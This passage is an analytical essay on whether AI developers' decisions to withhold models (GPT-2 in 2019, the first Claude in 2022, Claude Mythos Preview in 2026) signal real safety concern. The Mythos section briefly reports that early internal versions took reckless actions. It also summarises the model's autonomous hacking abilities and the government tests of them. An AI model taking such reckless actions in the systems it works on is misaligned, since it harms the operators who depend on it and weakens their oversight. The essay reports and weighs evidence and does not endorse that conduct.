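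OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because its text was only marginally more credible than that of the version already available. Comparing a new version with the last is a sensible way to estimate the additional harm from releasing it. But a developer that makes only this comparison can end up releasing a dangerous model through a series of small steps, none of which seems to need much justification.

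### Two students and $50,000 of computing

In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, released one.

*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted the code of the text generator GROVER. OpenAI had not released its training data, so the team collected similar text from links that Reddit users had recommended. Google provided the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000. The model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the test datasets.

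The two students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate. If two beginners could replicate it, many others could too, so keeping the weights private would not protect the public for long. They also argued that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available tools for recognising text that other language models had written. The students had tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about details of the model, without success.

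GPT-2 was replicated about six months after its February announcement. This lag applies only to the weights, since OpenAI had published the method at the start.

### Arguments over the delay

Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. Defenders could still train a detector on the full model's text without having the model, because from May they had around 250,000 samples from each model size at each of two settings. But an attacker could train GPT-2 further on texts of their choice, which OpenAI found made its output harder to detect, and researchers needed the weights to study that properly. OpenAI's November results also give Cohen some support, because detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate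 and robust.

Nobody measured either delay, so Cohen's comparison between them is a judgement. He may also have underestimated the value of slowing down poorly funded attackers. A $50,000 bill would hardly matter to a government, but it might deter a spammer who could use a free model straight away.

Withholding also delayed useful applications. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarizes a case study by Newman in which a doctor at Imperial College London took 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts. He could have done this sooner if the full model had been released earlier.

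The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published articles on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. When the photo editor appeared, people feared that it would be widely abused, but it did relatively little harm to society because everyone learned that photographs could be fake. The article argued that the public would learn to distrust generated text in the same way, and would do so sooner if the model was freely available.

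Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried mainly about astroturfing, or faking widespread public support. Fake comments opposing net neutrality in the United States had been easy to recognise because nearly all used the same format, whereas GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied ones. He also doubted that people could adjust to fake text as they had adjusted to fake photographs, because they mostly use pictures to support what they say in words. If readers couldn't tell whether a commenter was human, websites might have to verify everyone's identity, or people might listen only to those they already trusted, and he saw serious drawbacks in both.

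Zelikman conceded that somebody would probably publish an equivalent model within a few months, and that governments and large companies, which could gain the most from misusing one, could build their own. He defended the delay because it would give lawmakers some time to respond and let AI researchers practise making release decisions before the stakes were high. The benefit to lawmakers is speculative, as legislation usually takes longer than six months, but researchers could gain practice even if GPT-2 wasn't dangerous.

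### A publicity stunt or a trial of publication norms

Critics almost immediately accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academics who study language processing had reacted mostly negatively. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it private except to generate media hype. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering PR tactic. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* reports that another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had.

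In terms of the earlier model of two types of developer, the critics were saying that c, the net loss from withholding, was small or even negative. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost no sales. It lost goodwill among researchers and some scientific credit, but it gained far more press coverage than an ordinary release of a language model would have attracted. The coverage was useful whether or not readers believed the safety reason. If it was worth more to OpenAI than the lost goodwill and credit, a developer indifferent to safety would also have withheld the model. OpenAI may also have had particular use for attention that spring. In March it announced that it would change from a nonprofit to a hybrid with a profit-making arm, as Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and a company looking for investors benefits from being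 well known.

OpenAI said it wanted to test how the field might handle risky publications. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need many historical examples of high-stakes decisions, and that where none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". OpenAI had predicted in its charter, published nearly a year before GPT-2, that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, which gives this explanation some support.

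Other developers besides the makers of GROVER took up the idea. Hugging Face adopted a similar staged release, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought that the delay had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, one of the two institutions behind GROVER, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

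A trial of publication norms needs an audience as much as a stunt does, so the publicity doesn't show which one the staged release was. Zelikman counted the attention as a benefit because it might prompt legislation. OpenAI let journalists see the model before independent researchers could, which is hard to explain as part of a scientific trial. But a company interested only in headlines would have gained little from drafting a contract that other organisations could reuse, or from publishing a long report on its partners' findings. OpenAI was probably motivated more by publicity in the first week and more by the trial over the following nine months.

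Even if the staged release was a sincere trial, it is only modest evidence of a safety orientation, because OpenAI gave up so little to run it. It suggests that the people in charge took the risks of publication seriously, but it doesn't show how much revenue they would give up to avoid those risks.

### What the schedule committed OpenAI to

OpenAI's promises about timing were easy to check. In August, about six months after promising a review, it published one and said it planned to release the full model "in a few months". It did so in November, although others had released larger models in the meantime. OpenAI said it went ahead to give the AI community a complete example of a staged release.

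OpenAI's promises about safety were much vaguer than its schedule for making decisions, and they hardly limited what it could decide. In August, it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change the plan, but it did not say what findings or how much misuse. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether propaganda for four ideologies and a 95% detection rate should have been enough to stop the release.

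OpenAI had also committed to eventually releasing GPT-2, which a company that wanted to keep it as a trade secret would not have done. The final release therefore makes commercial secrecy a less likely explanation for the delay, though it would have been stronger evidence if it had come before OpenGPT-2, when the weights were still scarce.

A staged release also requires a developer to keep the later stages secure. Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before it published the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after this access began, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

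In 2024, Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, compared the GPT-2 decision to investing, where even someone who is right about what will happen is unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### What researchers thought in autumn 2019

The loudest critics of the decision may not have been typical of the field. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, after OpenAI had released the third version but not the full model, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

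Of the researchers surveyed, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, and only 20% agreed strongly. The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethical implications of publishing a piece of work. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

The survey also asked each respondent how openly researchers should share three parts of their work, chosen at random from seven. Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84% said that researchers must always share it, compared with 22% of those asked about the trained model. OpenAI had published its methods in February but withheld the trained model, so most respondents would not have accused it of breaking an absolute rule. They could still have disapproved, because the other 78% would include anyone who thought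 that researchers needed a very strong reason not to share a model, and such a person could have found OpenAI's reason too weak.

Supporting review does not imply supporting withholding, since a laboratory can discuss the ethics of a paper and then publish all of it. People who replied to the survey were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't, although academics and industry researchers gave similar answers about sharing. Zhang and colleagues give no earlier figures for these questions, so their results from the autumn of 2019 cannot show whether GPT-2 had changed opinion.

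## Delaying a finished model: Claude in 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its decision to withhold the model on the same day. Anthropic withheld the first version of Claude without telling the public until March 2023, the month it launched Claude. The delay probably cost Anthropic more than the staged release cost OpenAI, because Anthropic had a product to sell. But outsiders learned nothing from the delay while it lasted, and most of what they now know about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic.

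### Two accounts of one delay

The earliest dated statement about the delay seems to be two sentences in a paragraph on capabilities research in *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that after training Claude in the spring of 2022, it had put safety research ahead of public deployment, and that it had since begun deploying the model because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed.

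Amodei's emphasis was different in a February 2026 interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. Kamath suggested that Anthropic might be more credible if it openly admitted its profit motive. Amodei disagreed and listed things the company had done against its commercial interests, including delaying Claude and supporting chip policies that angered its suppliers. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to follow.

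These accounts are compatible, and *Core views* had warned before Amodei did in 2026 that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. But the accounts imply different rules for the next model. Waiting for the gap to narrow would mean holding back any model well ahead of what the public can use, whereas a company that only wants to avoid starting a race has no further reason to wait once somebody else has started one. Amodei called the episode a "one-time overhang", which fits the second rule. An outsider would need to know which rule Anthropic had followed before using the delay to predict how it would handle later models, such as Claude 3.

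The dates also differ slightly. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, has described an internal version running in the workplace chat app Slack from March 2022. TIME's 2024 profile of the company dates the decision not to release Claude to that summer. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the training to early 2022 and also describes what was happening at OpenAI.

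| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Anthropic has an internal version in Slack | Ben Mann |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude | Anthropic |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic decides not to release it yet | TIME |
| Mid-November 2022 | Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reach OpenAI | Daily Sabah |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public record |
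| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic discloses the delay | Public record |
| March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude | Public record |

Claude launched between nine months and a year after it was trained, but Anthropic was probably not holding back a finished product for all of that time. It may still have been developing the model before the summer. On Amodei's account, the reason for waiting was gone once ChatGPT came out on 30 November, yet Claude took about three more months to launch, which suggests that it still needed work. Fear of starting a race can therefore explain only the time between Anthropic's decision to wait and ChatGPT's release, which was three to six months, depending on when in the summer Anthropic decided. This roughly matches Amodei's own estimate that "probably the world gained a few months".

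### A signal sent too late

Kamath introduced the interview by promising to explain why Anthropic "secretly withheld a working model before ChatGPT existed". A wish for immediate public praise can't explain this decision, or any other unannounced withholding. But employees and investors presumably knew about it, and some may have thought better of Anthropic as a result.

Anthropic may also have expected public credit later. It disclosed the delay the same month it launched the product, when a reputation for caution would have been useful with customers. But a company that wanted to advertise its restraint would probably have given it more than two sentences in the middle of a long document. In 2026, Amodei came closer to advertising the delay when he cited it in answer to a question about credibility.

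A secret delay can't reassure rivals, however good the motives behind it. If OpenAI's leaders had known in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic had a chatbot and did not intend to release it first, they might have felt less pressure to hurry. But announcing the decision would have signaled to every other developer that a chatbot was worth building, and OpenAI could have used the delay to get ahead. Staying silent was therefore reasonable if Anthropic could keep Claude secret.

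### Did word of Claude hasten ChatGPT?

Anthropic may not have kept Claude's capabilities secret. In a forum discussion of *Core views*, one commenter asked whether they had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter's best guess, given a probability of only about 30%, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude.

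Four people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that Altman then told staff to prepare a chatbot as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

These sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier. Their account also differs from the commenter's guess, because OpenAI already had staff working on a "super-assistant" and its co-founder John Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface. Officials had considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The rumours seem to have changed OpenAI's schedule but not given it the idea for the product, and nobody told Reuters that OpenAI had copied anything from Claude.

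The dates allow a rough comparison of three possible histories.

| What Anthropic does | When the first of these chatbots reaches the public |
|---|---|
| Releases Claude as soon as it has to decide | Summer 2022 |
| Withholds Claude, but rumours reach OpenAI (what apparently happened) | 30 November 2022 |
| Withholds Claude and no rumours reach OpenAI | Perhaps March 2023 |

On these assumptions, withholding Claude delayed the start of the race by three to six months, and the rumours brought it forward by more than three. Both estimates may be too high. A chatbot from a little-known startup might not have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, so a summer release might not have started a race. OpenAI had considered the March date but not settled on it, so it might have launched earlier or later even if it hadn't heard about Claude.

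Another participant in the forum discussion ranked a developer's options from best to worst by how much they speed up AI: not building the system, building it in complete secrecy, building it and letting competitors find out, generating hype through demonstrations, and adding a public release to the hype. If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic aimed for complete secrecy, but competitors found out. That still did less to encourage a race than launching the product would have, and the decision to launch ChatGPT was OpenAI's alone. But as some participants pointed out, a developer worried about races could also have declined to build Claude. Anthropic answers in *Core views* that many safety methods can only be tested on large models.

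There is no evidence that Anthropic caused the leak deliberately, and unless it did, the leak does not count against its motives. But the leak suggests that good motives were not enough. Anthropic kept quiet to try to avoid a race, yet OpenAI seems to have learned that a rival chatbot existed without learning that Anthropic was holding it back, which may be the worst combination for a developer that wants others to slow down.

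### The CSET reading and the dispute at OpenAI

CSET discussed the delay in *Decoding Intentions*, its October 2023 report on costly signals, as one of two examples from companies that build language models. The other was the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, describing the model's risks. Researchers received the card well, but CSET thought it was less successful as a broader sign of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Google, for example, had responded to ChatGPT by creating a "green lane" to speed up its internal product reviews.

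CSET was more positive about Anthropic. In its view, by waiting to release Claude until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that seemed to follow ChatGPT. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, but sunk cost, the category suggested earlier for delays, seems to fit at least as well.

A more serious difficulty is that the delay was not public before March 2023. CSET described it as an attempt to promote industry norms, but other companies could hardly adopt a norm they had not heard of. CSET also took Anthropic's motive largely as given, stating that the company was not trying to recoup its losses through a larger market share later, a claim outsiders had no obvious way to confirm.

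Helen Toner, the OpenAI board member whom Altman rebuked over the report, had helped to write a comparison that favoured an OpenAI competitor. She wrote it for her job at CSET, not for the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker account of what followed, based on a source familiar with the events. Altman spoke to board members individually about replacing Toner. When they compared what he had told them, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly accepted that he had been "ham-fisted" but not that he had been manipulative.

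The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back after four and a half days, and Toner lost her seat. The quarrel over the report does not fully explain the dismissal. Columbia Journalism Review listed fighting within the board as one theory and a technical advance as another.

According to The Decoder, the confrontation arose because the report accused OpenAI of deliberately fuelling hype. CSET's wording was milder. It described ChatGPT as an intentionally inconspicuous "research preview" that set off a rush among competitors. An executive might still resent the comparison. If Altman thought it was worth fighting a director over, he presumably believed that a reputation for caution mattered to someone whose opinion OpenAI needed.

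Anthropic's general reputation, though not necessarily the delay, did bring it an opportunity that week. Reuters reported that OpenAI's directors, while looking for options after dismissing Altman, spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. The companies did not merge. If being trusted can lead to such an offer, a developer indifferent to safety might also accept a costly delay to earn that trust, although nobody could have planned for this particular opportunity in 2022.

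### Other reasons to wait

A developer indifferent to safety might have delayed Claude for several reasons. Each would make the delay weaker evidence of a safety orientation.

Claude may not have been good enough to sell in 2022. Amodei called it "an early version", and the model that Anthropic launched in March 2023 may not have been the one it had trained a year earlier. Language models of the time often made things up, which is a bigger problem for a company that charges for its product. But OpenAI showed in November 2022 that a chatbot could attract an enormous audience after two weeks of hurried preparation. Anthropic could also have released an unpolished Claude as a free preview if it had wanted attention.

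Anthropic's stated use of the model for safety research does not quite explain the delay either, because a company can study a model that it also sells. *Core views* lists Constitutional AI among the methods that need a large model. Amodei described this method to the Council on Foreign Relations as training AI systems to follow a set of principles. Anthropic therefore had good reason to train Claude and study it, but the research would have required a delay only if Anthropic lacked the staff or computing power to study and sell the model at the same time.

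Such a shortage is plausible, since Anthropic was little more than a year old in the spring of 2022 and running a chatbot for millions of people takes many expensive chips. However, limited computing power better explains a small launch than no launch, because Anthropic could have charged high prices or kept a waiting list to limit demand. Outsiders would need to see its computing contracts from 2022 to know how much spare capacity it had.

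Anthropic's funding might explain both why it delayed the release and why it stopped delaying. Its largest funder was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. While that money was available, Anthropic had little need for revenue, so waiting was relatively easy. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, which would have given Anthropic more reason to start selling. One forum commenter recalled that the company began a limited deployment about two months later and received an investment from Google about a month after that. Another participant doubted that Anthropic needed the revenue, given how much funding it could attract.

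Claude's release in March 2023 fits both explanations about equally well, because FTX's bankruptcy and the release of ChatGPT were only 19 days apart and either could have led Anthropic to launch. Internal records might show which did. If staff began preparing the launch between the two dates, money is the more likely reason. If they began in December, Amodei's explanation looks more likely.

Finally, Anthropic may never have wanted a mass-market chatbot. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of its early customers were businesses, which cared a lot about models behaving predictably. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring* notes that at launch, people could use Claude through other companies' products, including Notion AI, the search engine DuckDuckGo and Quora's chatbot service Poe. A company that plans to sell to businesses gives up less by missing the start of the consumer market. But Anthropic may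 have turned to businesses because OpenAI had already won over consumers, in which case the strategy resulted from the delay and can't explain it. The Fortune interview took place ten months after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show what Anthropic had planned in the summer of 2022.

These explanations are all compatible with the one Amodei gave. A young company with an imperfect model, few chips and enough money in the bank could still have worried about a race, and those circumstances would have made it easier to act on that worry. In the earlier model of two types of developer, each of these circumstances lowers c, what the developer loses by withholding, and so makes it more likely that an indifferent developer would also have withheld.

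### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei said in 2026 that the delay had been "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI because of it. He has an interest in saying so, because a costly delay is more impressive. The consumer market did turn out to be huge, though, and The Information (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users.

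Anthropic would not have gained all of those users by launching first. OpenAI was better known and already had many customers for the model behind ChatGPT. Since it could produce a competing chatbot in two weeks in response to a rumour, it could probably have answered a real launch nearly as fast. Anthropic's head start might have lasted a month or two. This makes the commercial loss look smaller and Amodei's worry more reasonable, because a rival's quick response would have started the race.

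Anthropic probably lost few sales over the three to six months, because its product was new and unreliable. It also lost publicity that would have helped it recruit and raise money, and the chance to learn from many users. These losses are harder to value, as is the possibility that users would have stayed with the first popular chatbot out of habit.

As with MIRI's rule, the leaders' motives should be judged by the loss they expected when they made the decision. Suppose they thought an early launch had a one in ten chance of winning a lead worth 500 and would otherwise bring in 10. By waiting in the summer of 2022, they gave up an expected 59. Judging only from ChatGPT's later success would put the loss at 500, and assuming the launch would have flopped would put it at 10. The leaders' real expectation may have been lower than 59, since even OpenAI, which had a similar product, did not expect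 ChatGPT to be a sensation.

Hindsight can also make the loss look too small. Anthropic recovered, and in June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. But Reuters reports that the company spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, and that its position changed only in late 2025, after a powerful update to its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic could not have counted on this turnaround in 2022. Its success with programmers also came from later decisions that it could have made even if it had launched Claude early. Measuring the loss would require comparing today's Anthropic with one that had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, which might be larger than today's company or might have been overtaken by the end of that year.

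## Limiting access to vetted users: Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022 without saying so publicly at the time. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, did not release it to the public, and published 244 pages about what it could do. No major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI withheld GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Selected companies and a British government institute could use Mythos Preview, so outsiders could compare Anthropic's account of the danger with those users' experience.

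### The April decision

A data leak in March had revealed Mythos Preview's existence, as Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) recounts, so Anthropic could no longer have kept the model secret. It officially announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to limit access largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wanted defenders to use this ability before attackers had it.

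Anthropic therefore offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

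A footnote in the system card states that the decision to limit access did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. Since no rule required the decision, it is better evidence of what the company's leaders wanted. But it was also not a commitment, because Anthropic could have opened access at any time without breaking its policy.

Anthropic also used the model for its own work. After a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, the company made an early version available to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to write code and do research, which makes withholding it less of a sacrifice.

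### Evidence without access

Anthropic let outsiders test Mythos Preview, unlike a laboratory that stays silent about a result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

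The model failed on a second network, which simulates industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version that captured the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Neither network had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this was like scoring a goal against the world's worst goalkeeper, but he still thought the model was "a big deal".

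These results make it unlikely that Anthropic withheld a weak product just to look cautious. They also make the stated reason plausible, although they can't show that it was what persuaded Anthropic's leaders.

The system card also includes unflattering material. Anthropic reported that early internal versions had taken reckless actions and that it found problems in its safety processes after staff began using the model. It judged the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic would probably have left this out of a pure advertisement, though a warning that the model's rare misbehavior is alarming also makes the model sound impressive.

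Anthropic's claim of danger was fairly narrow and concerned hacking. The company thought that catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. A developer trying to make a model sound as frightening as possible would have had little reason to add this. Outsiders can also test a specific claim about hacking more easily than a general one about danger.

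### The missing false-positive rates

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, was among the first to question Anthropic's evidence. She told The Observer in April that the company had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given any false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. She also told The Guardian that the restriction prevented independent experts from evaluating the claims.

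flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* also complained that the system card's cybersecurity section contained no count of zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed elsewhere to have found "thousands" of severe ones, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, that claim relied on just 198 manual reviews.

Anthropic later published better figures, which the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer broke down. The model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed about 1,590 (90.6%). This count is presumably separate from the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic credited to its partners. Ottenheimer correctly objected that the number of confirmed flaws was much smaller than the headline total. Still, a false-positive rate of about 9% reasonably answers Khlaaf's question,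 provided that the checkers did not start with the most convincing reports.

Some partners also thought the model raised fewer false alarms. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said it helped experienced staff reduce them, according to The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). The best contrary evidence comes from curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

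Khlaaf was right that the evidence in April was incomplete, and her request for a comparison with other tools has still been only partly answered. With only 198 manual reviews, Anthropic may not have had a reliable rate to disclose. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was hiding a bad rate or still checking, though a buyer who reasoned like Grossman's would have assumed the worst.

### How large the advance was

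In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" but suspected that the model was less dangerous than the company claimed. He was later more critical in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He noted that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing, a barrier that confines a program, turned off, and that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting. He also thought Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

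The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, also saw steady progress rather than a leap. He pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark where Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%. That gain nevertheless cut the failure rate by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

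Newport also cited an experiment by the startup AISLE in which eight cheap, openly available models all spotted a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. A reader replied under his article that AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Mythos Preview had to search through far more code without knowing where the flaw was. AISLE had described its results as an upper bound on what the small models could do alone.

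In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). Some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

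One of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview improved greatly uses 41 real flaws in a browser component, with the standard protections turned on. This only partly answers Marcus's objection about easy test conditions, because a model gets full marks for running its own code inside the browser's sandbox and doesn't have to escape it.

Epoch AI found less evidence of an advance in finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more high and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. However, Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them. Newport and Marcus were therefore probably right to doubt that finding flaws was a new skill, but they underestimated the improvement in exploiting them. That improvement matters more for Anthropic's stated reason for limiting access,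 since an attacker needs a working exploit.

If the critics had been entirely right, Anthropic could still have been sincere, because a cautious developer can overestimate a danger. But it would have given up less revenue by limiting access, since few customers would have paid a high price for a model barely better than its predecessor.

### Whether Anthropic was short of computing power

Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview because it lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted it. A company in that position would charge a high price and admit few customers, and Anthropic did both. If a shortage was the reason, Anthropic lost few sales by restricting the model, and the restriction is weak evidence that the company cares about safety.

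Later events fit this explanation less well. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos model cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted users, while the public could use Fable 5.2, a version of the same underlying model with safeguards. A shortage of chips can't explain why a company would sell a model to the public only with safeguards.

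This is only weak evidence about April, when Anthropic may have had both a capacity shortage and a safety concern. An outsider who can't see how much spare capacity it had that month should give the decision less credit than the full value of the lost sales would suggest.

### Fees, fame and lawsuits

Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". Marcus claimed that Anthropic's valuation jumped afterward. Critics had said much the same about GPT-2, but OpenAI wasn't selling that model, whereas Anthropic had a valuable product to hold back. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review do not remove the objection, because a company can profit from publicity about a real danger.

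Restricting access also lowered the risk of lawsuits and demands for regulation, which Anthropic could have faced if criminals had used a publicly available Mythos Preview to shut down a hospital.

Together, these benefits can greatly reduce c, the developer's net loss from withholding. Suppose that Anthropic stood to lose 100 in public sales but to gain 20 in fees and future business from its partners, 30 from publicity, and 15 from a lower risk of lawsuits. Then c was 35. If a reputation for safety was worth 40, as in the earlier examples, a developer indifferent to safety would also have withheld the model. If any one of the three benefits had been missing, c would have been at least 50, and only a safety-oriented developer would have withheld it.

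These figures are invented, and only Anthropic could supply the real ones. The credits suggest that partners' fees mattered little at first, although some partners are large companies that might become valuable long-term customers. The value of the publicity is harder to estimate because the leak had already drawn attention to the model. The April decision seems to be moderate evidence that Anthropic was safety-oriented. The company kept a strong model off the general market, probably at a real sacrifice, but it also had several selfish reasons to do so.

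### Fable 5, nine weeks later

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against dangerous uses, while Claude Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of vetted partners. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, says Fable 5 immediately ranked first on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, four points ahead of the next model. This suggests Anthropic had been withholding something customers would have wanted.

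Marcus took the release as proof that the original warning had been a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summarized Anthropic's approach as "scare, hype, release" and asked why a model that was too dangerous in April was safe enough in June. Anthropic answered that it had better safeguards. Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Fortune also reported that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week earlier.

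A short delay is a weaker signal, because giving up nine weeks of sales is easier than giving up a year's, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's stated reason was false. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was developing more widely available models and safeguards for them, so the June release followed its plan. Marcus's objection would be stronger if Anthropic had sold the unrestricted model to everyone.

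The main weakness is that Anthropic didn't say in April how good the safeguards had to be. If it had published a test and a required score, outsiders could have checked whether the safeguards were ready or the company had just wanted a new product before its share sale. Its leaders' expectations in April also matter, because if they thought building safeguards might take a year, they were willing to give up more than they eventually did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report on the original announcement, notes that Anthropic had not announced plans for a commercial release.

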